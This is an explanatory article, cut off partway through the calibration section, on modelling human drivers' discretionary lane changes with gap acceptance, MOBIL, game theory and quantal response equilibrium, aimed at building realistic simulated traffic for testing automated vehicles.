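# Bounded rationality in discretionary lane changing: modelling imperfect human drivers to test automated vehicles

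## What is a discretionary lane change, and in what sense is the driver's rationality bounded?

A discretionary lane change is one that a driver makes by choice, usually to go faster or to get out from behind a slow vehicle. Mandatory lane changes are those a driver has to make to follow the route or leave a lane that is ending. Traffic engineers model both kinds to study congestion and crashes, and developers of automated vehicles use such models to fill simulated roads with human-like traffic. In models of bounded rationality, the driver has limited information, time and ability to calculate, and so sometimes fails to choose the best option available. Many other lane-change models assume a driver who sees everything, calculates correctly and always chooses the best option.

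A discretionary lane change affects other road users as well as the driver. *Pricing lane changes* (Ji, Ramezani and Levinson, 2023) cites US government figures that link lane changing and merging to 5.3% of police-reported crashes in 2019, and an estimate that a single discretionary change delays four or five surrounding vehicles.

A car has caught up with a truck doing 86 km/h on a motorway with two lanes in each direction, in a country that drives on the right. The car's driver would like to do 120 km/h. The left lane is clear ahead, but a faster car is approaching in it from behind. The driver behind the truck is the lane changer, and the approaching car is the follower, because it would be directly behind the lane changer after the move. The lane changer can pull out now or wait for the follower to pass, and the follower can slow down or hold its speed. Whether pulling out is a good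 idea depends partly on what the follower does. De Roodt (2025) builds a driver model around this scene in *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

De Roodt considers discretionary lane changes harder to model than mandatory ones. A driver whose lane is ending has to move and only needs to find a safe moment. The driver behind the truck must also decide whether moving is necessary and worthwhile, and people differ a good deal on that. Ji and colleagues point out that a discretionary change may gain very little speed, whereas a driver who misses a mandatory one may have to brake hard, stop or turn back later, and so has reason to take more risk. A model fitted to on-ramp merges therefore reflects an urgency that the driver behind the truck does not feel.

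Discretionary lane changes are also hard to identify in practice, because a recording shows that a car moved left but not why. TU Delft's lecture slides *Lateral driving behaviour* sum this up as "no reasoning, only events". *Discretionary lane-changing behavior* (Jin, Knoop and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by using only cameras well away from the ramps of a Los Angeles motorway. Other researchers working from the same recordings had counted every move to the right as mandatory, but Jin and colleagues kept those moves in because ordinary discretionary rules could explain many of them. Analysts therefore differ in which recorded lane changes they label discretionary.

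### Gap acceptance and the MOBIL rule

Gap acceptance is the simplest account of how a driver judges safety. The driver compares the gap in the target lane with the smallest gap they would accept, and moves if it is large enough. In many models this is a second step, after the driver has found a reason to change lanes. *Development of Simulation-based Lane Change Control System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Choi, 2017) describes one such model, in which a formula first gives the probability that the driver wants to change lanes and a gap test then determines whether they can.

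Whether a gap is large enough also depends on how fast the follower is closing it. Sixty metres is comfortable if the follower is driving at the lane changer's own speed, but may not be if the follower is much faster. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, make this objection to models that consider only gaps and the driver's own speed. Their alternative is MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), which they had published with Dirk Helbing in 2007. MOBIL uses an ordinary car-following formula to convert gaps and speeds into accelerations, then compares each involved vehicle's current acceleration with its acceleration just after the proposed change.

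MOBIL has two conditions. The safety condition permits a change only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a fixed limit. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, put the limit at about 4 m/s², which is firm braking. The incentive condition requires that

> own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

where each "gain" is the acceleration after the change minus the acceleration before it, and the old follower is the vehicle behind the lane changer in the lane it leaves. The number p is the politeness factor. At p = 0 the driver cares only about their own progress, and at p = 1 a loss to someone else counts as much as a loss to themselves. The threshold, often 0.2 m/s², stops drivers from changing lane for a trivial advantage.

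The car-following formula that Treiber and Kesting pair with MOBIL is the Intelligent Driver Model. It gives a vehicle's acceleration as

> a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²], with d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, Δv the rate at which that gap is closing, and d the gap the driver wants under those conditions. The other symbols describe driving style. For a "normal" driver, Kesting and colleagues use a maximum acceleration a of 1.4 m/s², comfortable braking b of 2 m/s², a time gap T of 1.5 seconds, a standstill gap s₀ of 2 metres and a desired speed v₀ of 120 km/h.

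In this example, the truck and the lane changer both drive at 24 m/s (86 km/h), 45 metres apart, and nobody is behind the lane changer in the right lane. The follower drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with an empty lane ahead. The formula gives the lane changer an acceleration of almost zero behind the truck and 1.02 m/s² in the empty left lane, so its own gain is about 1.0 m/s². The follower is currently accelerating at 0.48 m/s². The effect of the lane change on the follower depends on how far back the follower is.

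| Gap between follower and lane changer | Follower's acceleration after the change | Driver with p = 0 | Driver with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | −5.2 m/s² | stays: unsafe | stays: unsafe |
| 60 m | −3.5 m/s² | changes | stays |
| 80 m | −1.7 m/s² | changes | stays |
| 120 m | −0.5 m/s² | changes | changes |

At 60 metres, for example, the follower goes from gaining 0.48 to losing 3.47, a drop of 3.95. Half of that drop, 1.98, is more than the lane changer's gain of 1.0, so the polite driver waits. The selfish driver pulls out, and the follower has to brake quite hard. The shortest gap that passes the safety condition is about 56 metres.

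### What the rule leaves out

The follower in this calculation makes no decision. Once the lane changer has moved, the follower brakes by the amount the formula gives. It cannot speed up to close the gap or slow down early to let the other car in. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) criticizes most lane-change models for taking the standpoint of the driver who moves and ignoring the interaction. Some rule-based models go further. Choi describes Peter Hidas's ARTEMiS model, which distinguishes free changes, where the gap is already large enough, from cooperative changes, where the follower slows down to widen it, and forced changes, where the follower has to brake harder. But in ARTEMiS, too, a fixed rule determines the follower's response.

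Driver error is missing as well. MOBIL receives the true gap and the true speeds. Suppose instead that the lane changer glances in the mirror, sees the follower 50 metres back and takes its speed for 97 km/h, when it is really 108. With the mistaken speed the formula predicts that the follower will brake at 1.7 m/s², which is mild. With the true speed it predicts 5.2, well past the safety limit. A misjudgement of 11 km/h has turned a change that the rule forbids into one that looks easy. (The real follower might brake less sharply than that: Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that their formula overreacts when another car cuts in close.)

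These omissions do little harm for some purposes, such as studying congestion. Kesting and colleagues show that simulated traffic made up of such drivers reproduces the stop-and-go waves seen on real motorways, which travel backwards at about 15 km/h. But they also write that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that any collisions in a simulation have numerical or kinematic causes and do not explain real ones. Testing how an automated vehicle copes with other people's mistakes therefore requires simulated drivers who make mistakes.

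Real lane changes also fit simple rules badly. Jin and colleagues checked 373 changes from the Los Angeles recordings against a set of rules from the 1990s, older and cruder than MOBIL. Under those rules, a driver changes lane when the vehicle ahead is about to hold them up, the gap in the next lane is larger, and the follower will be unaffected. Only about 45% of the changes met the first condition, 38% the second, and 60% the third. In 68 cases, the driver moved to a lane where the gap ahead was no larger and the vehicle ahead was no faster.

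A rule with a longer time horizon did better. Jin and colleagues supposed that drivers change lane if doing so will put them further along the road within nine seconds, assuming that the vehicles ahead keep their current speeds. That rule explained 76% of the changes, and 81% of the drivers who stayed in lane did not meet its condition. They chose nine seconds after looking at these same changes, so the 76% measures how well the rule fits, not how well it would predict other drivers. Still, many of the apparently pointless changes make sense for a driver thinking a few seconds ahead.

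### The lane change as a game between two drivers

In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the follower also has a choice. In the usual version, which Ji and colleagues adopt, the lane changer either changes or stays, and the follower either yields or does not. Each driver assigns a payoff, a number for how good the result is, to each of the four possible outcomes, and the four pairs of numbers form a payoff matrix. Ji and colleagues calculate payoffs from the speed a driver could gain, minus a penalty for the risk of a crash. The penalty rises as the time to a possible collision shrinks and as the likely injuries get worse, and a trade-off ratio converts it into the same units as speed.

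Here is a matrix of this type. The numbers are invented, and the lane changer's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower yields | Follower does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer changes** | 2, −1 | −6, −6 |
| **Lane changer stays** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The standard way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither driver can do better by changing only their own. *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2022) applies the same definition to a lane change between an automated vehicle and a human driver, with costs to minimise instead of payoffs to maximise. In the matrix above, "change, yield" is an equilibrium because the lane changer prefers 2 to 0 if the follower yields, and the follower prefers −1 to −6 if the lane changer moves. By the same check, "stay, do not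 yield" is also an equilibrium.

So two perfectly rational drivers could settle on either outcome, and the matrix gives them no basis for choosing between the two. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. The lane changer moves one time in six and the follower yields three times in four, which leaves each of them indifferent between their own two options. In one encounter in 24, they clash because the lane changer moves and the follower refuses to yield. These clashes result from the equilibrium strategies rather than from mistakes, so a near miss in a recording need not be human error.

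Some modellers avoid the tie by letting one driver move first. *Pay to change lanes* (2019) reports that most game-theoretic lane-change models use either Nash equilibria or Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to an action and the other player responds.

According to Ji and colleagues, these solutions assume that both drivers are rational, that each knows the other is, and that both know every available strategy and every payoff, including the other person's. In practice, the lane changer would have to know how a stranger in another car weighs a few seconds against a small chance of a crash, and would have to trust that stranger to have worked out the same equilibrium. Ji and colleagues present these as simplifying assumptions and do not claim that drivers reason this way.

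Their payoffs also simplify the crash cost, which depends on the gaps, the speeds and whether the lane changer moves, but not on whether the follower yields. So although the situation is modelled as a game, a follower who refuses to give way adds danger only through the gaps and speeds used in the calculation.

Later models relax the assumption of perfect play. Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, note that earlier lane-change games mostly assumed Nash equilibrium. They instead use quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) lists other extensions, including different attitudes to risk and games that the two drivers play repeatedly.

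### Simon's idea and the driver's limits

The idea behind these changes comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows the options and can calculate which is best, with a chooser who has only the knowledge and computing power that people actually have. Simon wrote that human reasoning is at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to what game-theoretic models imply.

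Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes how people fall short of omniscience. They do not know all the alternatives, they are uncertain about relevant outside events, and they cannot calculate all the consequences. They cope by searching for options and taking the first that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. These limits do not make people irrational. Simon preferred to describe them as being as rational as their limits allow, whereas he noted that the economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximising.

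According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. Readers therefore learn little from seeing a lane-change model called "boundedly rational" unless they know which limit the modeller has in mind. Five limits matter most for a driver changing lane.

Drivers misjudge the speed of other vehicles. In de Roodt's model, they perceive positions and accelerations perfectly but perceive speed late and with random error. Assuming perfect perception of acceleration is generous, because acceleration is hard to judge by eye. Misperception can also make drivers want to change lanes. A 1999 note in *Nature*, reproduced in the Indian Institute of Science's lecture slides *Lane Changing Models*, suggests that drivers may be under an illusion that the next lane is moving faster.

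Drivers have limited attention. They cannot watch the truck ahead and the mirror at once, so their knowledge of the follower is always slightly out of date. In the worked example, the follower closes the gap by 6 metres every second, and the shortest safe gap is 56 metres. A driver who sees a gap of 60 metres, looks ahead for one second and then pulls out is moving into a gap of 54 metres, which is 2 metres too short.

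The driver also has limited time. Kesting and colleagues put human reaction time at about a second, during which the follower covers 30 metres. Starting from 120 metres back, the follower takes less than eleven seconds to reach the point where the change stops being safe, and the lane changer has to notice the opening, weigh it and act within that time.

Drivers have limited foresight. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, and found that looking only for clearly winning positions cut the number worth examining to under a hundred. Drivers must narrow the possibilities at least as drastically. The nine-second rule of Jin and colleagues only projects the vehicles ahead at constant speed, and the drivers in de Roodt's model plan eight seconds ahead.

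**Attitude to risk.** De Roodt gives each driver a personal threshold of acceptable risk. Drivers with a high threshold adjust their plans later, sometimes relying on the other driver to react first. This belongs on the list with a reservation, because a driver who knowingly accepts a tight gap may be reasoning perfectly well and mind the danger less. In game-theoretic terms, that is a difference in payoffs, not an error. An observer, though, may be unable to tell a bold driver from one who has misjudged the follower's speed.

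### Recordings, and the two uses in testing

Simon conceded that perfect rationality is convenient because a theorist can work out a person's behaviour from the situation alone. If rationality is bounded, the theorist must also measure its limits. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that unrealistic assumptions do not matter if a theory's predictions are good enough. Simon replied that individual decisions can be observed directly, second by second if necessary, and that a theory about them should be tested against those observations.

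For driving, the observations come mainly from three public datasets of vehicle movements. NGSIM, a US government project, filmed traffic from fixed cameras beside American roads, including the Los Angeles lane changes that Jin and colleagues studied. The highD dataset contains 60 drone recordings of German motorway traffic. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains the movements of road users around Waymo's automated vehicles, recorded by the vehicles' sensors.

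De Roodt distinguishes two uses for models of human drivers in testing automated vehicles. One is as background traffic, the simulated vehicles around the one under test. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* that random driving on real roads takes enormous distances to yield statistically meaningful results, while simulation is cheap and repeatable. Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulated drivers, who should react to the vehicle under test much as people would. Geller and colleagues describe MOBIL as one component for building such drivers.

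The other use is as a standard of competent driving for judging the automated vehicle's behaviour. Most models built for this purpose cover rear-end conflicts, such as a car cutting in or braking ahead. De Roodt found that a few had begun to cover mandatory lane changes, but that discretionary ones remained largely unaddressed. The two uses also require different driver models, because drivers in background traffic should misjudge gaps about as often as real people do, while a standard of competence should leave out most of those misjudgements.

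## How does a model with errors predict whether a driver will change lane?

In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), drivers favour the better options but don't always choose them, and each expects the other to do the same. "Quantal" refers to a choice between separate options, such as changing lane or staying. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that such an equilibrium exists and fitted it to data from a range of experiments.

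Take the car behind the truck again, with a new set of invented payoffs (the lane changer's first).

| | Follower yields | Follower refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer changes** | 2, −1 | −4, −3 |
| **Lane changer stays** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

"Change, yield" and "stay, refuse" are both Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the lane changer changes lane one time in three and the follower yields two times in three.

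### From payoffs to probabilities

The lane changer has to decide without knowing what the follower will do, and so needs a belief about it. Call the believed chance of yielding q. Changing lane brings 2 with probability q and −4 otherwise, so its expected payoff is

> 2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4

Staying brings 0 whatever the follower does. Changing is therefore the better option when q is above 2/3.

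The follower has to estimate p, the chance that the lane changer moves. Yielding has a payoff of −1 whether or not the lane changer moves. Refusing has a payoff of −3 if the lane changer moves and 0 if it stays, so its expected payoff is −3p. The advantage of yielding over refusing is therefore 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3.

A perfectly rational lane changer would stay every time at q = 0.66 and move every time at q = 0.67. QRE replaces that jump with a gradual rise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the approach to psychologists who asked people to compare the intensity of two lights or two sounds. People's answers became more random as the difference shrank. One early rule made the chance of choosing an option equal to its share of the total payoff, but this breaks down when payoffs are negative, as several are here.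 The logit rule avoids the problem by using exponentials:

> chance of changing = e^(λC) / (e^(λC) + e^(λS))

Here C and S are the expected payoffs of changing and staying. Dividing top and bottom by e^(λC) turns the rule into σ(λ(C − S)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. So for a given λ, the probability of changing lane depends only on the difference between the two payoffs.

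The rationality parameter λ sets how steep the curve is. At λ = 0, the driver chooses at random. At λ = 1, the driver picks an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time, and at λ = 3 this rises to 95%. Drivers make large mistakes less often than small ones. At λ = 1, a driver picks an option that is one unit worse 27% of the time and one that is four units worse 2% of the time.

λ is an imperfect measure of how rational drivers are, partly because it has no natural scale. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so drivers with a λ of 3 in one paper are not necessarily more rational than drivers with a λ of 1 in another.

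The randomness in the logit rule can be explained in two ways. One is that the driver misjudges each payoff by a random amount and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a certain bell-like distribution, this gives exactly the logit rule, with a higher λ for smaller errors. But Goeree and colleagues point out that the randomness may also come from influences the analyst has not measured, and that economists more commonly read it this way. For example, a driver who is late for work may be acting sensibly but look erratic to someone who sees only gaps and speeds. A low λ may therefore mean that drivers are careless, or that the payoff formula leaves out something they care about.

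### Making beliefs match behaviour

So far q has only been a belief. The "equilibrium" in QRE is the requirement that beliefs be right. The chance of yielding that the lane changer expects must equal the chance with which the follower, who also chooses by the logit rule, really yields. The same must hold for the follower's belief about the lane changer. This gives two equations:

> p = σ(λ(6q − 4))
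>
> q = σ(λ(3p − 1))

The answer can be found by trial and error, since no formula gives it directly. If λ is 1 and the lane changer starts by expecting the follower to yield half the time, changing has an expected payoff of −1, and the lane changer moves with probability p = 0.27. A follower who expects this has little reason to yield and does so with probability q = 0.45. That is less than the lane changer assumed, so the lane changer becomes more cautious and p drops to 0.22. Further rounds take p to 0.18, then 0.16, until it settles at 0.13 with q at 0.35, where each driver's belief matches the other's behaviour.

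The table gives the solutions for several values of λ. A clash is an encounter in which the lane changer moves and the follower refuses to yield.

| λ | Chance of changing, p | Chance of yielding, q | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 9% |
| 3, near "stay, refuse" | 0.00001 | 0.05 | almost none |
| 3, in between | 0.40 | 0.64 | 14% |
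| 3, near "change, yield" | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.3% |

A small change in payoffs can have a large effect because each driver responds to the other. Suppose the truck is slower, so that a successful lane change is worth 3 to the lane changer instead of 2. With λ still at 1, the only solution moves from p = 0.13 to p = 0.86, and the follower's chance of yielding rises from 0.35 to 0.83. The higher payoff makes the lane changer somewhat more likely to move, which gives the follower more reason to yield. That makes moving safer, so the lane changer becomes even more likely to move.

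In the Nash equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, the lane changer's probability stays at exactly one in three whatever the lane changer's own payoffs, because it depends only on the follower's payoffs. Laboratory evidence favours QRE here. Goeree and colleagues describe a game where, in Nash equilibrium, one player chooses evenly between two options, however large the prize attached to one of them. In experiments, players chose the option with the larger prize more often.

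### When the equations have several solutions

At λ = 3 the equations have three solutions. In one the lane changer almost never moves, and in another it almost always does. Both have the same payoffs and λ, so knowing those values is not enough to predict what will happen in this encounter. In this example, the extra solutions appear once λ passes about 1.18. More rational drivers are harder to predict here because they can coordinate well in two different ways.

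A modeller who wants a single forecast needs a rule for picking a solution. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version supplies one for almost all games. The modeller starts at λ = 0, where both drivers choose at random, and follows the solution as λ rises. In the example, this path runs through p = 0.39 and p = 0.13 and ends at "stay, refuse". *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium the path selects in coordination games with two players and two options each, such as this one. However, two strangers on a motorway have no particular reason to follow this rule.

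Another approach is to ask which solutions would last. Goeree and colleagues argue that the middle solution in this kind of coordination game is unstable. In the example, if followers come to expect slightly more lane changes than 40%, they yield more often, lane changers respond by moving more often, and behaviour shifts to the "change, yield" solution. If followers expect slightly fewer, behaviour shifts to "stay, refuse". The result therefore depends on what drivers expected at the outset. Two regions with equally rational drivers and the same payoffs could settle into opposite habits, and a model fitted in one would then fail in the other.

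When the equations have multiple solutions, an arbitrary detail of the code can also determine whether the simulated car pulls out, without anyone noticing. A program that solves the equations by repeated substitution will usually stop at the first solution it reaches. For example, suppose λ = 3 and each driver initially expects the other to choose either action with equal probability. The program ends at "stay, refuse" if it updates the lane changer first, and at "change, yield" if it updates the follower first.

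Recorded averages can also mislead. Suppose half of all encounters follow the "change, yield" pattern and half follow "stay, refuse". On average, lane changers move about half the time and followers yield about half the time, which looks like random choice at λ = 0. But random drivers would clash in 25% of encounters, while these drivers clash in roughly 0.1%. To distinguish them from random drivers, an analyst has to look at what both drivers did in each encounter as well as at each driver's average.

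Some modellers avoid the difficulty by changing the order of play. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Yu Song first calculates the follower's chance of yielding from the follower's own payoffs, then has the lane changer take that chance into account. The calculation runs once, in one direction, and has one answer. But it leaves out the mutual adjustment that distinguishes QRE from ordinary logit choice, although Song still calls it QRE. In three of Song's four models, the lane changer's payoff for cutting in is the same whether or not the follower yields, so the follower's choice has no effect on the predicted lane change.

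### Can the model be wrong?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE, in its most general form, can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type. The general form allows the errors for one option to differ systematically from those for another, so a suitable choice of errors can make even a bad option likely to be chosen.

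Goeree and colleagues reply that this freedom disappears under the standard assumption that errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. A driver must then choose the better option more than half the time, whatever the value of λ. In the worked example, lane changers can therefore move in more than half of encounters only if followers yield in more than two thirds. A recording in which lane changers moved in 60% of encounters and followers yielded in 60% would contradict the model at every λ. The assumption allows only about 36% of the possible combinations of p and q. Using the logit rule with one λ for both drivers narrows these further, from an area to a set of curves.

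That test depends on knowing the payoffs. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets them as amounts of money. On a motorway, nobody knows how much a follower values not having to brake, so researchers have to choose or estimate the payoffs as well as λ. This restores much of the freedom to fit the data that the assumption about errors had removed.

### The model of Wang and colleagues

Arbis and Dixit fitted their QRE model to on-ramp merges, which are mandatory. The main study of discretionary changes came three years later, in *Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022). They argue that drivers understand their surroundings too poorly to meet the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, and that the equilibrium solutions usually differ a good deal from what drivers do.

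The players are the lane changer and the follower. Song, who rebuilt the model to compare it with newer ones, describes how it calculates their payoffs. The lane changer's payoff is a weighted sum of four numbers. The first, the lane changer's acceleration according to the Intelligent Driver Model, represents progress. The other three measure danger by the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which is how hard a vehicle must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. They are the DRACs for the lane changer behind the truck, the lane changer behind the next vehicle in the target lane, and the follower behind the lane changer. The follower's payoff combines the follower's acceleration with its DRAC behind the lane changer and behind the vehicle ahead in its lane. Both payoffs therefore include the danger that the lane changer creates for the follower.

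DRAC is a much milder measure of danger than the one in the MOBIL rule. In its usual form, it is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. For a follower closing at 6 m/s from 60 metres back, this comes to 0.3 m/s², hardly more than the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator. The Intelligent Driver Model gave 3.5 m/s² for the same follower because it also includes the braking needed to restore a comfortable distance. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the apparent risk of a lane change therefore depends heavily on the relative weights of the two measures.

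Song reports that Wang and colleagues set these weights by the entropy weight method, which gives more weight to quantities that vary more from case to case. This is a statistical convention, and the weights don't necessarily reflect drivers' priorities, because a quantity can vary a lot without drivers caring much about it. Wang and colleagues then estimated the QRE parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. They used a version of the NGSIM recordings that other researchers had reconstructed to reduce measurement noise.

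The model is distinctive because λ changes during the encounter. The driver moves from an initial to an eventual level of rationality, at a speed set by a learning rate. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the driver's limitation as decaying exponentially over the decision time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as drivers becoming more aware of their surroundings, and therefore more rational, as they decide.

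In the worked example, if λ rises from 0.5 to 1 while the gap and the speeds stay the same, the lane changer's probability of moving falls from 0.39 to 0.13. A driver who pulls out at first glance is making a choice that the same driver would usually reject after a longer look. In simulated traffic, a rising λ concentrates such mistakes at the start of the encounter instead of spreading them evenly, as a fixed λ would.

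But the estimates may not show learning, because fitted λ would also rise if the payoff formula described the end of an encounter better than the beginning. By the end, the cars are closer, one option may be clearly better, and the lane changer may already have started to drift across. The choice is then easier to predict, even if the driver has become no more rational. Lian and colleagues question the fixed time pattern for a different reason. In their model of left turns across oncoming traffic, a neural network estimates each driver's rationality from the state of the interaction, so rationality can depend on what the other vehicle is doing.

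Wang and colleagues report that more than 91.5% of their model's predictions agreed with the data. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of drivers made the more common choice. They also report that the model predicted better than an earlier game by Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar (2015). That game was one of the first to treat a discretionary lane change as a contest between two drivers, and Talebpour and colleagues used it to study how payoffs change when vehicles exchange information by radio.

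Outperforming an earlier game-theoretic model does not by itself show that bounded rationality improved the predictions, since the two models may also differ in their payoffs. The cleanest comparison would keep the payoffs of Wang and colleagues and make λ very large, which turns QRE into Nash equilibrium. Both versions would have to be tested on drivers not used to fit either one, because on the fitting data a model with a fitted λ can hardly do worse than one with λ fixed at an extreme value. How far the result applies to other roads is also uncertain, because Song found that the model did much worse on aggressive cut-ins recorded on German motorways.

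*Game Theory-Based Discretionary Lane Changing Controlling Compulsory Behavior In Conflicting Situation* (Rahman, 2021), a smaller study, gives separate results for each driver's decision. It fitted a QRE model of congested traffic to 92 lane-changing cases from NGSIM and tested it on 40. The false-alarm rate was 10.8% for changing lane and 0% for staying, but 36.4% for yielding and 42.9% for refusing. With 40 test cases, these percentages correspond to 4 in 37, 0 in 3, 12 in 33 and 3 in 7, so the 0% rate for staying is based on only three cases.

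The follower's decisions were much harder to predict, probably in part because they are harder to observe. A recording clearly shows a car crossing a line to change lane, but yielding may involve only a slight reduction in speed, and a driver can slow down for other reasons, such as a brake light further ahead. Errors in predicting the follower also affect predictions about the lane changer, because in QRE the chance of changing lane depends on the chance that the follower yields.

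### Do drivers know what to expect?

QRE allows drivers to make poor choices but assumes they have correct expectations of one another. *A Game-Theory-Based Approach to Modeling Lane-Changing Interactions on Highway On-Ramps* (2023) notes that drivers "do not always have the correct expectations or beliefs" about one another, yet it adopts logit QRE, which it describes as assuming correct average beliefs. This assumption is weaker than it may sound, because the lane changer needs to know only how often followers in such a situation yield, not what this particular follower will do.

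Even so, *M Equilibrium* (2018) criticises QRE as too demanding because it requires everyone to hold the same, correct beliefs, even when working them out means solving equations like the pair above. Goeree and colleagues quote an experimentalist with the same complaint, who said, "I like the QR but not the E."

*S Equilibrium* (2023) compares what people in thirteen laboratory games expected others to do with what those others did. In all thirteen, the average belief differed from the average choice, which contradicts QRE. But 78% of the beliefs were "consequentially unbiased", which roughly means that their errors didn't change which option looked better.

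In the worked example, followers yield 35% of the time at λ = 1. A lane changer who believes they yield 20% of the time still sees correctly that staying is better, and moves 6% of the time instead of 13%. One who believes they yield 80% of the time moves 69% of the time. If followers still yield 35% of the time, that driver clashes with them in 45% of encounters, compared with 9% in the equilibrium. Testers of automated vehicles would want simulated drivers to show this kind of overconfidence occasionally, but standard QRE excludes it by assumption.

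Defenders of QRE reply that people learn what to expect. Goeree and colleagues accept that people's beliefs may be wrong in new situations, and recommend other models for those. They consider equilibrium more plausible when people have faced the same situation many times with different partners.

Their example is an experiment in which pairs of sellers chose prices between 60 and 160, with new partners in each round. The cheaper seller sold more. Nash equilibrium predicts a price of 60 however large that advantage is. When the advantage was small, prices averaged 121, and QRE predicted 128 using a λ estimated from a different game. When the advantage was large, prices averaged 68 and QRE predicted 78. Prices in that version started at 88, close to the prediction of a model in which players reason only a step or two ahead, and fell as the sellers gained experience.

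Motorway driving resembles the later rounds more than the first. An experienced driver has met thousands of followers, nearly all strangers, and has had many chances to learn how often they give way. The alternatives also have problems. In level-k models, people assume that others reason one step less than they do, but only 3.7% of beliefs in the thirteen games of *S Equilibrium* matched these models' predictions.

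A model can relax this assumption and still use QRE. Goeree and colleagues describe versions in which λ differs between people and each player may misjudge the λ of others. They cite some evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are. In a lane-change model, a driver who did this would expect followers to behave more randomly than they actually do.

The argument from experience also depends on good feedback. The sellers in the experiment could learn from the prices their partners had set, but a driver who pulls out in front of a faster car is looking ahead by the time the follower brakes, and may never find out how hard it had to brake. Drivers who misjudge followers could therefore keep doing so for years, as long as the followers make room.

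## How are the parameters estimated from recorded traffic?

Researchers estimate the payoffs and λ of a QRE model from recorded traffic, a step called calibration. They usually use maximum likelihood, selecting the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the earlier example of the car behind the truck, λ can be estimated while the payoffs stay the same. A recording might contain ten such encounters, in which the lane changer moved twice and the follower yielded four times. At λ = 0.5, the model's lane changers move 39% of the time and its followers yield 52%. At λ = 1, the figures are 13% and 35%. Multiplying the probabilities of all twenty choices shows that this record is about two and a half times as probable at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.5, so λ = 1 is the better estimate of the two.

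Real calibrations also have to estimate the payoffs. Arbis and Dixit describe every step of such a calibration for mandatory merges from an on-ramp. Their fitted values do not apply to the driver behind the truck, whose lane change is discretionary, but the same procedure can be used.

### From video to a list of choices

Arbis and Dixit used all 45 minutes of the NGSIM recording made in April 2005 on Interstate 80 at Emeryville, California. An on-ramp there tapers into the outermost lane. They counted an encounter each time the rear of a ramp vehicle passed the front of a vehicle in that lane, because this is the earliest moment the ramp driver could pull in ahead.

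There were 735 such encounters. The researchers dropped those in which either vehicle was travelling below 10 km/h, reasoning that these provide little information about safety or giving way, which left 397. The traffic was still dense and slow, with lane changers averaging 31 km/h and followers 17 km/h.

Each encounter then needed two labels. The lane changer "merges" if it takes the gap in front of this follower, either immediately or further along. The follower "gives way" if its acceleration at the moment of passing is −0.25 m/s² or lower. Arbis and Dixit set the threshold a little below zero so that noise in the data would not cause steady driving to be labelled as giving way.

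By this definition, a ramp driver who passes three cars and merges in front of the third appears in the list three times, twice as not merging and once as merging. The 397 encounters are therefore not independent pairs of drivers.

### The payoff table

In the table below, the lane changer's payoff comes first. Here v is the lane changer's speed, u is the follower's speed, and d is the distance the lane changer has left before the ramp lane ends.

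| | Follower gives way | Follower does not give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer merges** | 0, G | a₁v², b₁u² |
| **Lane changer does not merge** | a₀ + a₂d, G | a₀ + a₂d, 0 |

The squared speeds represent kinetic energy, and therefore how severe a crash would be. They appear only where the lane changer merges and the follower does not give way. G, the payoff of giving way, is a constant b₀ plus three weighted terms: the follower's distance to the end of the ramp lane, and the speeds of the vehicle ahead and the lane changer, each relative to the follower.

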